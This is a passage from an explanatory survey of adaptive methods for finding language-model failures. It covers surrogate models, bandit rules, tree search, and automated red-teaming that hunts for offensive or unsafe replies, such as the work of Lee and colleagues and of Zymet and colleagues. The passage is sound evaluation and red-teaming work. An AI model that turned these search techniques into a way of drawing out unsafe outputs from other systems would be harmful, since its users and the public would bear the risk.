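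$$\alpha(x) = \begin{cases} k_t(x,x) & \text{if } \mu_t(x)+\beta\sqrt{k_t(x,x)} \ge \lambda,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The rule first keeps only the questions that could plausibly reach the failure threshold $\lambda$, then picks the most uncertain of them. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0$, only the car question qualifies. With $\beta = 1.5$, the time-zone question also qualifies, because $0.1 + 1.5 \times 0.3 = 0.55$ is above the threshold, and the rule picks it because its variance is higher. So $\beta$ sets the balance between exploitation and exploration, and a fairly small change in $\beta$ can reverse the choice.

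An older rule, *expected improvement*, weighs the chance of a high score against its size:

$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = E\bigl[\max(f(x)-f^{+},\,0)\bigr].$$

The bar $f^{+}$ is normally the highest score so far, so the search keeps looking for something worse. In *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) wanted many failures instead of one extreme failure, so they capped the bar at the failure threshold. They also subtracted a penalty for wording that overlapped with failures already found. With the bar at 0.5 and no penalty, expected improvement is 0.18 for the car question and 0.013 for the time-zone question.

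### How close a few probes come to the average

Huang and colleagues tested the estimation half of ProEval on nine benchmarks with 16 models, taking each model in turn as the target. The table shows how many percentage points the estimates for Gemini 2.5 Flash were from its true failure rate when it answered only 1% of the questions, which was between 7 and 20 questions.

| Benchmark | Random sampling | Raw embeddings | Adjusted embeddings | Other models' scores |
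|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 4.0 | 1.8 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no reasoning) | 6.2 | 12.8 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| MMLU (law questions) | 6.3 | 8.0 | 7.3 | 0.6 |
| GQA (questions about images) | 5.2 | 17.7 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| DICES (safety of conversations) | 10.0 | 17.8 | 25.3 | 6.7 |
| Average of all nine | 6.7 | 10.6 | 7.3 | 1.5 |

ProEval beat random sampling on all nine benchmarks when it used other models' scores. It did worse than random sampling on seven of them when it used raw embeddings, and on five when it used adjusted embeddings. The headline result, that ProEval needs 8 to 65 times fewer samples to come within one percentage point, comes from the version that uses other models' scores and covers one target model and four benchmarks.

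The count of samples also stops the first time an estimate comes within one point of the true rate, even though later samples can move it out of that range again. At the 1% budget, the score-based version was off by 1.3 to 1.6 points on three of those four benchmarks. An evaluator who doesn't know the true rate can't tell when to stop, so the practical saving is probably smaller than the reported one.

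Most of the gain comes from the earlier scores rather than the choice of questions. When Huang and colleagues used the score-based surrogate with randomly drawn questions, the average error over the nine benchmarks fell from 6.7 points to 2.7. Adding the acquisition rule cut it to 1.5. A cautious evaluator might still prefer the random draw, because its plain average remains a fair estimate even if the surrogate is wrong.

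None of these figures includes the answers needed to produce the earlier scores. Scoring 15 other models on GSM8K's 1,319 questions takes nearly 20,000 answers. A developer who tests every new version on the same benchmark already has these scores, but someone with a new benchmark has to generate them or use embeddings instead.

### Targets that don't resemble their predecessors

The method can fail badly when the target model makes different mistakes from earlier models. For Gemma 3 12B on GSM8K, the score-based estimate was off by 29.8 points, compared with 6.3 for random sampling. For Claude Opus 4.5, it did worse than random sampling on four of nine benchmarks. Three of those differences were under one point, but on DICES the error was 18.1 points, compared with 13.2 for random sampling.

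In a harsher test on GSM8K, Huang and colleagues built the surrogate from only two source models at a time. The worst pairs produced up to 100 times as much error as the best, and the best pair varied by target.

To address this, ProEval groups models by their question-by-question results on other benchmarks and uses only models from the target's own group as sources. It gives no estimate if the group has fewer than three sources, which happened in 17 of 78 trials. The average error in the other 61 was 2.7 points, compared with 3.9 when it gave an estimate in every trial. Using all the other models as sources, without grouping and with an estimate in every trial, gave a similar average error of 2.8 points, though the median error was 1.3 points, against 1.1 with grouping. The main benefit of grouping may be the warning it gives when a target is unusual.

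Huang and colleagues also prove that their estimator is unbiased and bound its error, assuming that all the models' scores come from a single Gaussian process. The bound is informative only when there are more earlier models than test questions. They argue that this can happen during development, when a team saves hundreds of versions of a model. Their own experiments used 16 models and at least 700 questions, so the bound is not informative there.

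### Mapping skills instead of questions

Afkanpour and colleagues applied the same method to whole skills. They used o4-mini to divide mathematics into 10 areas and 78 skills and to write 8,529 problems, about 109 for each skill. Each result for the surrogate therefore took over a hundred answers, so skipping a skill saved far more work than skipping a question.

They used half of the skills for learning and the other half to check the predictions. The surrogate began with two skills chosen at random and added one at a time. With o3-mini as the target model, both acquisition rules reduced the prediction error at a similar pace, but the rule based on average variance reduced the surrogate's uncertainty faster. The experiment compares the two rules only with each other and not with a random baseline, so it can't show how many skills an evaluator could safely skip.

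A falling variance is also weak evidence by itself, because the update formula shrinks the variance with every result, whether or not the predictions are accurate.

### Finding failures among existing questions

Both ProEval and the method of Lee and colleagues can search a fixed pool of questions for those a model is most likely to get wrong. In ProEval's test on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a budget of 100 probes, the search using raw embeddings reached a failure rate of 48.0% on StrategyQA, compared with 17.3% for random choice. On GSM8K, the rates were 30.0% and 7.0%. The search found its first failure after three or four probes, compared with about ten for random choice.

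The raw embeddings that made the StrategyQA average less accurate also nearly tripled the failure rate there. This is probably because finding failures requires only a rough ranking of questions, while estimating an average also requires the predictions to be right about the overall level.

The failures were somewhat less varied than those from random choice. The StrategyQA search scored 0.54 and random choice scored 0.59 on Huang and colleagues' measure of variety, which combines topic entropy with the spread of the embeddings.

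Lee and colleagues worked on a much larger scale. They sent the chatbot BlenderBot-3B 20,000 probes from each of five pools, which held between 63,000 and a million messages each. They counted a reply as a failure if a classifier marked it as offensive. A Gaussian process can't easily handle that many results, so they fitted it to a well-spread subset and sent the probes in batches.

They also compared against a method that uses less compute, which runs the classifier on the message alone and chooses the messages with the highest scores. The table gives the failure rate among probes for each approach.

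| Pool of messages | Random | Ranked by message score | Surrogate with embeddings | Surrogate with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom (generated) | 0.8% | 7.8% | 10.3% | 12.4% |
| OPT-66B (generated) | 4.2% | 41.5% | 11.4% | 52.5% |
| ConvAI2 | 1.1% | 4.8% | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 2.8% | 6.5% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 25.2% | 57.2% | 50.2% | 57.5% |

The surrogate with embeddings beat random choice on every pool, by a factor of 2 to 13. But on three of the five pools it did worse than the simple ranking, which doesn't use the target model's answers. A single relevant score per message was often more useful than a general-purpose embedding. The ranking needs a classifier score for every message in the pool, which is reasonable only when scoring a message takes far less compute than getting an answer from the target model.

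Lee and colleagues warn that their classifier sometimes marks harmless replies as offensive. A surrogate makes that problem worse because it can't distinguish the classifier's mistakes from the target model's. After a few false alarms, it may direct more probes to the area where the classifier errs.

### Writing new questions near predicted failures

A pool contains only the questions that somebody has already written. ProEval offers three strategies, each of which builds on the one before:

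1. *Superlevel-set sampling* picks questions from the pool with the failure rule.
2. *Generative synthesis* shows the generator three to five of the picked questions and asks for a new one with the same pattern of reasoning.
3. *Topic-aware exploration* also gives the generator a topic, chosen by an upper-confidence rule, and asks it to carry the pattern over to that topic.

For example, if the picked questions are all about counting apples, generative synthesis will probably produce more questions about counting apples. Topic-aware exploration might produce questions about train timetables that require the same reasoning.

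The table below shows failure rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Gemini 3 Pro as the generator and 100 probes per run. All the guided methods use raw embeddings.

| How the generator worked | StrategyQA style | GSM8K style |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 30.3% | 7.3% |
| Random topic | 20.0% | 5.3% |
| Random examples | 22.3% | 6.3% |
| Examples the surrogate picked | 40.3% | 27.7% |
| Examples the surrogate picked, plus a topic | 26.0% | 31.3% |

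Topic-aware exploration found more than four times as many failures as unguided generation on maths problems, but fewer on StrategyQA-style questions. The unguided StrategyQA-style questions were less varied, with an overall diversity score of 0.64 against 0.74 for the topic-aware ones, so more of their failures may have been repeats.

The unguided failure rate of 30.3% is also higher than in any of the other pairings. When Gemini 3 Pro wrote unguided StrategyQA-style questions for four other target models, failure rates ranged from 5.1% to 20.5%. When five other generators wrote them for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates ranged from 6.5% to 15.1%. Topic-aware exploration beat unguided generation in all of those pairings. With GPT-5 as the target, for example, it reached 17.2% against 5.1%. The loss on StrategyQA may therefore be specific to one pairing, but the study examined that pairing most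 closely.

The best evidence that the surrogate itself helps is the comparison between random and picked examples, because the generator had examples to copy in both cases. The rate rose from 22.3% with random examples to 40.3% with picked ones on StrategyQA, and from 6.3% to 27.7% on maths. Part of the rise on maths could come from a difference in instructions, because the generator was also told to mimic the reasoning of picked examples but was only asked for a problem similar to the random ones. On StrategyQA, it was told to mimic the reasoning in both cases.

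### Are the new failures real?

The generator wrote the answer key as well as the questions, so a wrong key could look like a failure of the target model. Four of the study's authors solved 80 of the generated questions by hand to check. Gemini 3 Pro had answered 72 correctly. On the other eight, the target model's answers were as follows:

- On five, it gave the same wrong answer as the key, so the program recorded a pass and missed a real failure.
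- On two, it gave a different wrong answer, so the recorded failure was real.
- On one yes-or-no question, it gave the right answer with flawed reasoning.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the reported failure rates are a lower bound. The check found five missed failures and one doubtful one, which supports this conclusion, but eight questions are too few to confirm it. The check also does not compare guided questions with unguided ones, and a generator meant to write harder problems may also write more broken ones.

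The paper prints only five maths failures as examples of its guided method, and two of them are broken problems. In one, Peter is 40 and the solver must find Quinton's age from two conditions that contradict each other. Peter's age in five years must be double Quinton's age three years ago, which makes Quinton 25½, but Quinton must also be half as old as Peter was when Quinton was born, which makes Quinton 13⅓. In the other, a contestant answers 15 questions and gets three times as many right as wrong, which is impossible in whole numbers.

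Afkanpour and colleagues had a second pass of o4-mini check each generated solution, then reviewed 180 problems by hand. Only one of the 159 solutions that passed the automatic check was wrong. The check also rejected 14 correct ones, a small loss when new problems are easy to generate.

### Following similar passages through Wikipedia

A search can also get its answer key from a document. Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, used 28.8 million passages from Wikipedia to look for facts that models get wrong. Their method, *stochastic error ascent*, has no Gaussian process and simply looks for passages similar to those that caused errors:

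1. The program draws 40 passages from 13 broad categories.
2. GPT-4o writes 25 multiple-choice questions on each passage, including rewordings, and the target model answers them.
3. The program marks each passage on which the target gets more than half of the questions wrong.
4. It finds the 50 passages most similar to each marked one and draws the next 40 at random from all of these.
5. It stops following a marked passage if the passages it led to have an average error rate below one half.

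Twenty rounds used 20,000 questions and cost about $29 to $77 per target model, or 0.14 to 0.38 cents per question. Writing the questions cost around $30 for every target. Judging was almost free because the questions were multiple choice.

The main baseline was AutoBencher, an earlier program that builds hard benchmarks from Wikipedia topics. On 2,000 questions each, the average error rate over eight target models was 38% for stochastic error ascent and 30% for AutoBencher. For DeepSeek-V3, the rates were 42% and 26%. Song and colleagues also report finding 40.7 times as many errors as a method called Automated Capability Discovery, but this is weak evidence about efficiency because it compares the number of passages with a high error rate to the number of failed tasks.

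Song and colleagues tested the idea more directly by replacing the similar passages with random ones for four target models. The overall error rate then barely rose over the 20 rounds, so similarity to past errors was clearly helping.

The answer key looks sound too. Five students checked 1,000 questions against the source passages and found every answer correct.

It is less clear how many distinct weaknesses the search found. Song and colleagues picked five of GPT-4o's errors at random for closer study, and four were about artworks or exhibitions, such as which gallery showed a particular artist in 2019. A search that keeps moving to the nearest passage can easily use up its allotted questions on obscure facts of one kind, and an error rate doesn't show whether this has happened.

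### When similar text fails differently

All the methods that use embeddings assume that similar questions tend to fail together. The leap-year questions break this assumption, because changing just the year from 2028 to 2027 removes the trap, while changing the setting from a hotel to a library keeps it.

Embeddings mostly reflect subject matter. Afkanpour and colleagues confirmed that theirs place skills from the same area of mathematics close together, but this doesn't show that a model weak in one skill will be weak in nearby ones. A model that struggles with one kind of integral may do well on another.

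The assumption is more plausible for skills than for single questions. Averaging a model's results over a hundred problems reduces the effect of accidents such as an unlucky number or an ambiguous word, so the average is likely to vary gradually between related skills.

Song and colleagues tested how well a passage's text alone predicts whether a model will make errors on it. They took 4,402 passages from a long search with GPT-4o as the target and trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which ones would lead GPT-4o to answer more than half of their questions incorrectly. BERT was right only 66% to 68% of the time, depending on its size. It is hard to say how much better this is than always guessing the more common outcome without knowing how often that outcome occurred. The task was also harder than sorting through Wikipedia as a whole, because the search had already selected most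 of these passages for their similarity to earlier errors.

Better representations of the text help to a limited extent. Huang and colleagues compared four embedding models on StrategyQA with 50 probes, and the error in the estimated average ranged from 4.3 points for the best model to 9.0 for the smallest. When they also blended in the target model's written reasoning, the error fell from 12.8 points to 7.1 on StrategyQA and from 12.5 to 0.1 on ToxicChat, a set of user messages that the target has to check for toxicity, but rose from 8.0 to 10.4 on law questions. The reasoning exists only after the target model has answered, so this approach can reduce how many answers need to be judged but not how many the target has to generate.

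The topic experiment hints at what a similarity measure should capture. With raw embeddings, moving the picked examples to a new topic kept the failure rate high on maths but cut it from 40.3% to 26.0% on StrategyQA. Maths failures may depend on the structure of the reasoning, which stays the same when the topic changes, while StrategyQA failures may depend more on particular facts. This is only a guess, because adding a topic changed neither rate with the adjusted embeddings.

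Before relying on the assumption that similar probes tend to fail together, evaluators can check it using probes they have already run. If 200 random probes produced 20 failures, they can find the other probe most similar to each failure and count how many of these 20 neighbours also failed. If similarity were useless, about two would have failed. If ten did, probing near known failures is likely to find more failures than probing at random.

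Even when the check succeeds, it covers only the kinds of failure that the random probes hit. For questions far from every tested one, the covariances are close to zero, so the prediction returns to its starting value. A surrogate built on embeddings has no evidence of failures there, and only its high variance can lead the search to test those questions.

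## How should the budget be split between new topics and known weak spots?

A surrogate model needs a measure of how similar questions are, and embeddings often give a misleading one. A simpler approach is to sort the possible tests into topics and count the probes run and failures found in each. Before each probe, the evaluator chooses between a topic that has produced failures (exploitation) and one that has had few probes (exploration).

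### The upper-confidence rule

Mathematicians call this a *multi-armed bandit* problem, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler with a fixed number of coins faces a row of machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. Trying more machines uses up coins on poor ones, but a gambler who settles on one too early may choose the wrong one. For an evaluator, the machines are topics, the coins are probes and a payout is a failure by the target model.

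The *upper-confidence rule* gives each topic $i$ the score

$$U_i = \frac{f_i}{n_i} + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}},$$

where $n_i$ probes on the topic have found $f_i$ failures and $N$ is the number of probes on all topics together. The next probe goes to the topic with the highest score. The first term is the observed failure rate. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as a topic receives probes and grows slowly while it waits. The evaluator chooses $\beta$, which sets the size of the bonus.

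Suppose the travel agency's model has had 22 probes on three topics:

| Topic | Failures | Failure rate | Score with β = 1 | Score with β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 4 in 10 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Prices | 1 in 10 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| Time zones | 0 in 2 | 0.00 | 1.24 | 0.37 |

With $\beta = 1$, the rule picks time zones even though the model has never failed there, because two passes are very little evidence. If the model passes two more time-zone questions, the score for time zones drops to 0.89 and the rule returns to dates.

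With $\beta = 0.3$, the rule picks dates immediately. If the failure rate on dates stayed at 40%, the rule would not return to time zones for nearly a hundred probes. With $\beta$ above about 0.58, it would pick time zones first.

### Thompson sampling

*Thompson sampling* makes the same choice by weighted random selection. For each topic, the program keeps a *Beta distribution*, a curve showing how plausible each failure rate is given the results so far. The curve starts flat, and after $f$ failures and $s$ passes it is $\text{Beta}(f+1,\,s+1)$. The program draws one random rate from each topic's curve and probes the topic with the highest draw.

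In the example, dates has the curve Beta(5, 7) and gets the highest draw 73% of the time. Time zones, with Beta(1, 3), gets it 22% of the time, and prices, with Beta(2, 10), gets it 5% of the time. A topic with few probes has a wide curve, which sometimes produces a high draw. The curves narrow as results come in, so exploration decreases without manual adjustment.

The lottery is also convenient when probes run in parallel. If the draw is repeated 20 times before any results come back, about 15 probes would go to dates, four to time zones and one to prices. The plain upper-confidence rule would choose the same topic all 20 times.

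Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, measured how much this saves on agent tests. They took 70 airline-booking tasks from the τ-bench benchmark and 824 recorded runs by a GPT-4o agent, then replayed the runs in the order each allocation rule would have selected them. Every task had a weight from 1, for looking something up, to 5, for an action that can't be undone. Their Thompson sampler multiplied each draw by the task's weight. A second version also used facts known in advance, such as whether a task changes a flight date, to improve its first guess about untried tasks.

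The table shows the total weight of the failures each rule found, as a share of what a perfect choice with hindsight would have found.

| Rule | 50 runs | 300 runs | 700 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal runs for every task | 24.9% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Highest failure rate so far | 66.5% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| Highest failure rate times weight | 82.1% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling | 81.8% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
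| Thompson sampling with known facts | 86.1% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

With 50 runs, the best rule scored 3.5 times as much as equal allocation but found only about twice as many failures, roughly 44 against 22. The rest of the gain came from favouring tasks with high weights, which an evaluator can do without a bandit. The simple third rule was nearly as good at 50 runs, and Thompson sampling did clearly better than it only in the middle of the range.

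Much of the saving came from using fewer runs on the 24 of 70 tasks that the agent never failed in any recorded run. Equal allocation used 34% of its first 50 runs on those tasks, while the best rule used 2.8%. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn against treating a task with few runs as safe, because it is unexamined.

Equal allocation found a failure in almost half of its runs in this experiment, and a bandit learns quickly when failures are that common. At a failure rate of 1%, 50 probes would produce one failure or none, leaving the bandit almost nothing to learn from.

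### When there are more topics than probes

The upper-confidence rule has to try every topic once before it can compare them, because it gives untried topics an infinite bonus. With thousands of topics, this first pass can use up the budget.

Xu, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale*, faced this choice when they looked for texts that are hard to translate. They had a model list about 3,200 topics and used a rule called *ε-greedy*. With probability ε, which they set to 0.7, the program probes a topic it has never tried. Otherwise it probes the topic with the highest average difficulty so far. A cap on probes per topic keeps the program from using its whole budget on one.

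After 6,000 probes, or fewer than two per topic, the ten topics that ε-greedy rated hardest had a true average difficulty of 24.0 on a scale from 0 to 100. The ten topics that were actually hardest averaged 24.6, and random choice reached 16.6.

Random choice also overestimated the difficulty of its ten topics. The estimate was 35.8, more than twice the true figure, because a single unlucky translation can put a topic with only one or two probes at the top of the list. The ε-greedy estimate was correct to two decimal places. So returning to a known weak spot also helps to show whether the weakness is real.

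Xu and colleagues tried a version of ε-greedy that skips a topic if topics with similar keywords were easy. It did no better than plain ε-greedy, which suggests that difficulty varies sharply between related topics.

Like a surrogate model, a bandit can end up favoring topics that a judge wrongly scores as difficult. When a scoring program called MetricX guided the search, its difficulty scores for the chosen topics rose from 17.3 after 2,000 probes to 20.1 after 20,000, while a second judge's scores for the same topics fell from 6.5 to 5.7. Guiding the search by the average of the two judges' scores kept both fairly high, at 15.3 and 18.0.

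### Rewarding only new failure modes

Under all the rules so far, a tenth leap-year error counts as much as the first. *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2012) studies a bandit problem in which only new finds count. The problem came from electricity grids, where operators may have only minutes to find as many dangerous faults as possible among more than 100,000 candidates.

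Their rule, Good-UCB, replaces the failure rate with $h_i/n_i$, where $h_i$ is the number of distinct finds from source $i$ that have turned up exactly once in the whole search:

$$G_i = \frac{h_i}{n_i} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln 4N}{n_i}}.$$

A source probably has more weaknesses to discover if most of those found so far have appeared only once, and probably has few left if every one has appeared several times.

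Suppose all four date failures in the earlier example are the same leap-year error, while the one price failure is of a new kind. With $C = 0.3$, dates scores 0.20, prices 0.30 and time zones 0.45, so dates drops from first place to last. If the four date failures had been four different modes, dates would have scored 0.60 and stayed first.

The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) notes that when a search draws on several sources for interesting items, a source can be very good for a few tries and then useless. A search that starts badly can also catch up, because the items it missed are still there. In a simplified version with very many items, Bubeck and colleagues show that splitting tries equally among the sources is best only if every source holds the same number of interesting items.

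To use this rule, the program has to detect a repeat as soon as it happens. That is easy with identical grid faults but much harder with wrong answers that might share a cause.

### Monte Carlo tree search

A bandit chooses from a fixed list of options, while *Monte Carlo tree search* adds new options beneath those that have done well. The method comes from game-playing programs, where each branch is a possible move. *LLM Post-Training* (2025) explains that thousands of random simulations gradually concentrate the search on the most promising branches.

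When the branches are tests, one cycle has four steps:

1. *Selection*: the program starts at the root and keeps moving to the child with the highest upper-confidence score, until it reaches a test with room for another child.
2. *Expansion*: the generator writes a new test based on that one.
3. *Simulation*: the target model answers the new test and the judge scores the answer.
4. *Backup*: the program adds the result to the counts of every test on the path back to the root.

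Each fork in the tree is therefore a small bandit problem, and a failure deeper down raises the observed failure rate of every test above it. Simulated games take very little compute, but here each simulation is a probe that costs money, so an evaluator may be able to run only hundreds of them.

*Prism* (Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2025) applies tree search to programming. Each node is a combination of programming concepts and a difficulty level, and the search has three phases with different rewards. The first phase rewards success, so the search soon moves on to harder combinations. The second rewards failed tests, repeated attempts and the need for outside help. In the third, the search writes several new problems for each weak combination. A model has a systematic weakness if it fails most of these problems, since a single failure may come from trouble with that particular problem.

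### PROBELLM's two trees

PROBELLM (Huang et al., International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) keeps one tree for new topics and another for known weak spots. It uses the upper-confidence rule both to choose a tree and to choose within it.

The search begins by running questions from an existing benchmark until the target model has failed several. Each of these failures becomes a starting point in both trees. In every cycle the program chooses a tree, follows the scores down to a test and asks the generator for a new one:

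- In the *broad tree*, the program sorts all the tests so far into groups by embedding and takes the most central test from each group. It shows these to the generator and asks for a question on a different topic.
- In the *local tree*, the generator keeps the topic and changes details such as names or attributes.

A test's score depends on how often the target model failed the tests that descend from it. A question the model answered correctly can therefore score well if its variants cause errors.

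The generator can run Python code and search the web, both to write the question and to work out the reference answer. If its code still fails after three retries, the program discards the test and doesn't count it toward the budget. GPT-5.2 compares the target model's answer with the reference. Every question needs a definite right answer, so this version of the method doesn't cover open-ended tasks such as giving advice.

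Huang and colleagues also argue mathematically that the search approaches the best possible failure rate in the long run. The argument uses a standard result about the upper-confidence rule. On average, an option whose failure rate is $\Delta$ below the best receives at most

$$\frac{8\ln n}{\Delta^2} + 1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3}$$

of $n$ probes. This has no force for a short search. If the best option fails 40% of the time and another fails 10%, the formula allows up to 414 probes on the worse one out of a total of 100. It also concerns the rate of failures and not the number of failure modes. PROBELLM's selection rule likewise counts a repeated error in full, even though the paper's stated goal puts a cap on the credit for each mode.

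### From failures to failure modes

After the search, PROBELLM groups the failures by how the model went wrong. GPT-5.2 compares each wrong answer with the reference and describes the error, and PROBELLM embeds the question and the description together. A clustering method called HDBSCAN then finds dense regions of these embeddings and leaves out any failure outside them.

The next step is to describe each group in words. The program gives a language model a few failures from the middle of the group and a few from its edge, and it pairs each edge failure with the most similar question that the target model answered correctly. These nearby successes show where the weakness stops. For the leap-year error, the nearest success might be the same question about 2027. With that example, the language model can describe the weakness as failing to account for leap days, where it might otherwise have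 described a general trouble with dates around the end of February.

One group in the paper came from questions about designing databases. The target model stored the author's name in the table of books but also created a separate table of authors, which defeats the purpose of separating them. It also wrote rules that most database systems can't enforce. A developer can learn what to fix from this description, whereas a list of failed questions would show only that the model is weak at database design.

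### What PROBELLM found

Huang and colleagues ran 100 tests on each of five benchmarks for 12 target models. They compared PROBELLM with PAIR and with AutoDetect, which looks for patterns in a model's failures and writes harder questions about them. The table shows the share of questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered incorrectly. GPT-5.2 generated the questions for all three methods.

| Starting benchmark | PAIR | AutoDetect | PROBELLM |
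|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 35% | 45% | 75% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% | 46% | 90% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 46% | 67% | 86% |
| SuperGLUE (language understanding) | 44% | 38% | 71% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 40% | 56% | 78% |

Each test costs under ten cents, so all 500 tests on one target model cost less than $50. The comparison somewhat favours PROBELLM, because it starts from questions that the target has already failed, and the probes that found those failures don't count towards its 100. The two other methods start from a sample of benchmark questions, whether or not the target fails them.

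PROBELLM's failures also fell into more and smaller groups than failures on the existing benchmarks did:

| Target model | Groups from benchmarks (average size) | Groups from PROBELLM (average size) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 (30) | 10 (11) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 (60) | 19 (13) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 (114) | 11 (14) |
| Ministral 14B | 6 (25) | 18 (11) |

For Llama, the two sets of groups contain almost the same number of failures, about 240 each, so the number of failures doesn't explain the difference. Part of the difference may come from subject matter. The embeddings include the question, and the broad tree is designed to cover new topics, so the same mistake in two subjects could end up in two groups.

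HDBSCAN left between 32% and 51% of failures ungrouped across the five target models for which the paper reports this figure. On Llama, it left 37% of PROBELLM's failures ungrouped, compared with 61% of AutoDetect's and 77% of PAIR's. An isolated failure may be a fluke or the only sign of a rare weakness, and clustering can't distinguish the two.

The groups also shift somewhat with the clustering settings. Huang and colleagues repeated the clustering with 25 combinations of settings. Pairs of failures that shared a group in at least one combination did so in 55% to 82% of them on average, depending on the target model. At the lower end, a pair is separated almost half the time, though Huang and colleagues describe the stability as high.

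Five people with computer-science training checked samples of the results. They judged 93.6% of the questions answerable and 96.4% unambiguous, and they judged 93.6% of the reference answers correct. They agreed with GPT-5.2's marking every time. When they saw four failures from one group and one from another, they identified the odd one out 93% of the time. They rated the written descriptions between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5 for accuracy, detail and usefulness. The appendix doesn't give the number of tests they checked.

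A 6.4% error rate in the reference answers matters more for strong target models than for weak ones. Llama failed 80% of its tests, so wrong reference answers could explain at most about 8% of its failures. GPT-5.2 failed only 29% of its tests in a separate comparison. If the error rate was the same there, wrong reference answers could explain up to 22% of its failures.

### Good aim or hard questions?

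A 90% failure rate could mean that the search found this model's particular weaknesses, or that GPT-5.2, with a code interpreter and a search engine, wrote questions too hard for any small model.

The most direct experiment to isolate the effect of the search would keep the generator and its tools but choose tests from the tree at random. Huang and colleagues compare PROBELLM only with other complete methods, so their results don't separate the effect of the search from that of the tools. They do report that tests written with the tools caused more errors than simple rewordings did, which suggests that the tools account for part of the difference.

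Failure rates rose with depth in the tree on four of the five benchmarks, and on SuperGLUE they dipped slightly at the fourth level. This pattern would be expected if the search were closing in on weak spots, but also if each generation of questions were simply harder than the last.

The number of groups is also a poor measure of how well the tests are aimed. Across target models, it has a correlation of 0.86 with the failure rate. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that weaker models have more varied weaknesses, but more failures will usually form more groups anyway. Llama had about 400 failures in 19 groups and DeepSeek-V3.2 had about 209 in 10, which is about 21 failures per group for both.

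GPT-5.2 failed an average of 32% of the tests when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them and 46% when the weaker Llama 3.3 70B did. A weaker model is unlikely to write harder valid questions, so some of the extra failures may come from mistakes in its questions or reference answers.

The paper doesn't settle how to split a budget between the two trees. The broad tree's share ranged from 27% to 82% of the tests, with no clear relation to the failure rate. Huang and colleagues conclude that an adaptive split is better than a fixed one. But the program set each split in response to its results, so a run may have had many local tests because local tests happened to work well in it. Measuring what the adaptive rule adds would require runs with a fixed split.

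Giving one model's hardest tests to other models would help show whether a search found that model's particular weaknesses or just tests that are hard for any model. Xu and colleagues did this for their translation topics. Out of about 3,200 topics, the ten hardest for one translation system ranked on average between 10th and 48th for another, so the search had mostly found topics that are hard for every system. The systems still made different mistakes on these topics. In translations from English to Ukrainian, errors of meaning made up 54% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors and 38% of Gemma 3 27B's. An evaluator can therefore reuse a list of hard topics for a new model, but needs to examine the new model's answers to see how it fails.

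### Ten thousand trials with cautious and aggressive settings

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that shows more clearly what happens when a search favours known weak spots. In its safety tests, the generator's instructions combine one of 50,500 subjects with one of 13,311 styles. This gives about 670 million possible pairs, too many to keep counts for each.

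They used a form of Thompson sampling in which a small neural network predicts how likely a pair is to succeed. A pair succeeds if a judge model marks the target's reply as unsafe. In each trial, the program draws 500 random pairs, and the network produces a prediction and an uncertainty for each. The program then draws a random score for each pair around its prediction and runs the pair with the highest score. It never reuses a successful pair, so the network has to learn which kinds of pair work. One parameter sets how widely the random scores spread, from narrow for an aggressive search to wide for a cautious search that explores a lot.

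These are the results of 10,000 trials against Llama 3 70B:

| | Random pairs | Cautious | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Successful tests | 876 | 1,552 | 4,500 |
| Distinct subjects among them | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Average similarity between them | 0.262 | 0.265 | 0.352 |

The aggressive search had almost three times as many successes as the cautious one but covered 20% fewer subjects. Each of its successful subjects appeared about four times, and its successes grew more alike as the run went on. The cautious search covered the most subjects of the three, and its successes were about as varied as those from random pairs. The order was the same for the two other target models. The aggressive setting is therefore better for collecting many examples to retrain a model, and the cautious one for building a broad list of weaknesses.

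Even the aggressive search stayed varied in style, with 2,933 different styles among its successes. A single average can hide this kind of difference, so it makes sense to measure variety separately for each property of the tests.

Adaptation helped most on models where random testing succeeded least often. The aggressive search multiplied the success rate by 5.1 on Llama 3 70B, but only by 2.3 on Mistral 7B, where random pairs already succeeded 25% of the time. The search added little to the running time, which was 10 to 12 hours either way. The success rates all depend on a single judge model, and Zymet and colleagues note that it may have produced both false positives and false negatives.

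They also tested whether what the network learned was specific to one model. They trained it against Mistral 7B, froze it and ran 5,000 trials against Llama 3 70B. The aggressive version succeeded 25.4% of the time, compared with 8.8% for random pairs and 45.0% for the version trained on Llama. A little under half of the Llama-trained version's advantage over random pairs therefore came from weaknesses that the two models share.

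The cautious version reached 18.4% after the transfer, compared with 15.5% when trained on Llama. This may be because the 15.5% includes the early trials, when the network had learned almost nothing. If the target model is expensive to run, an evaluator could train the search on a cheaper model before probing the target.

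## How many rounds of adaptation are worth paying for?

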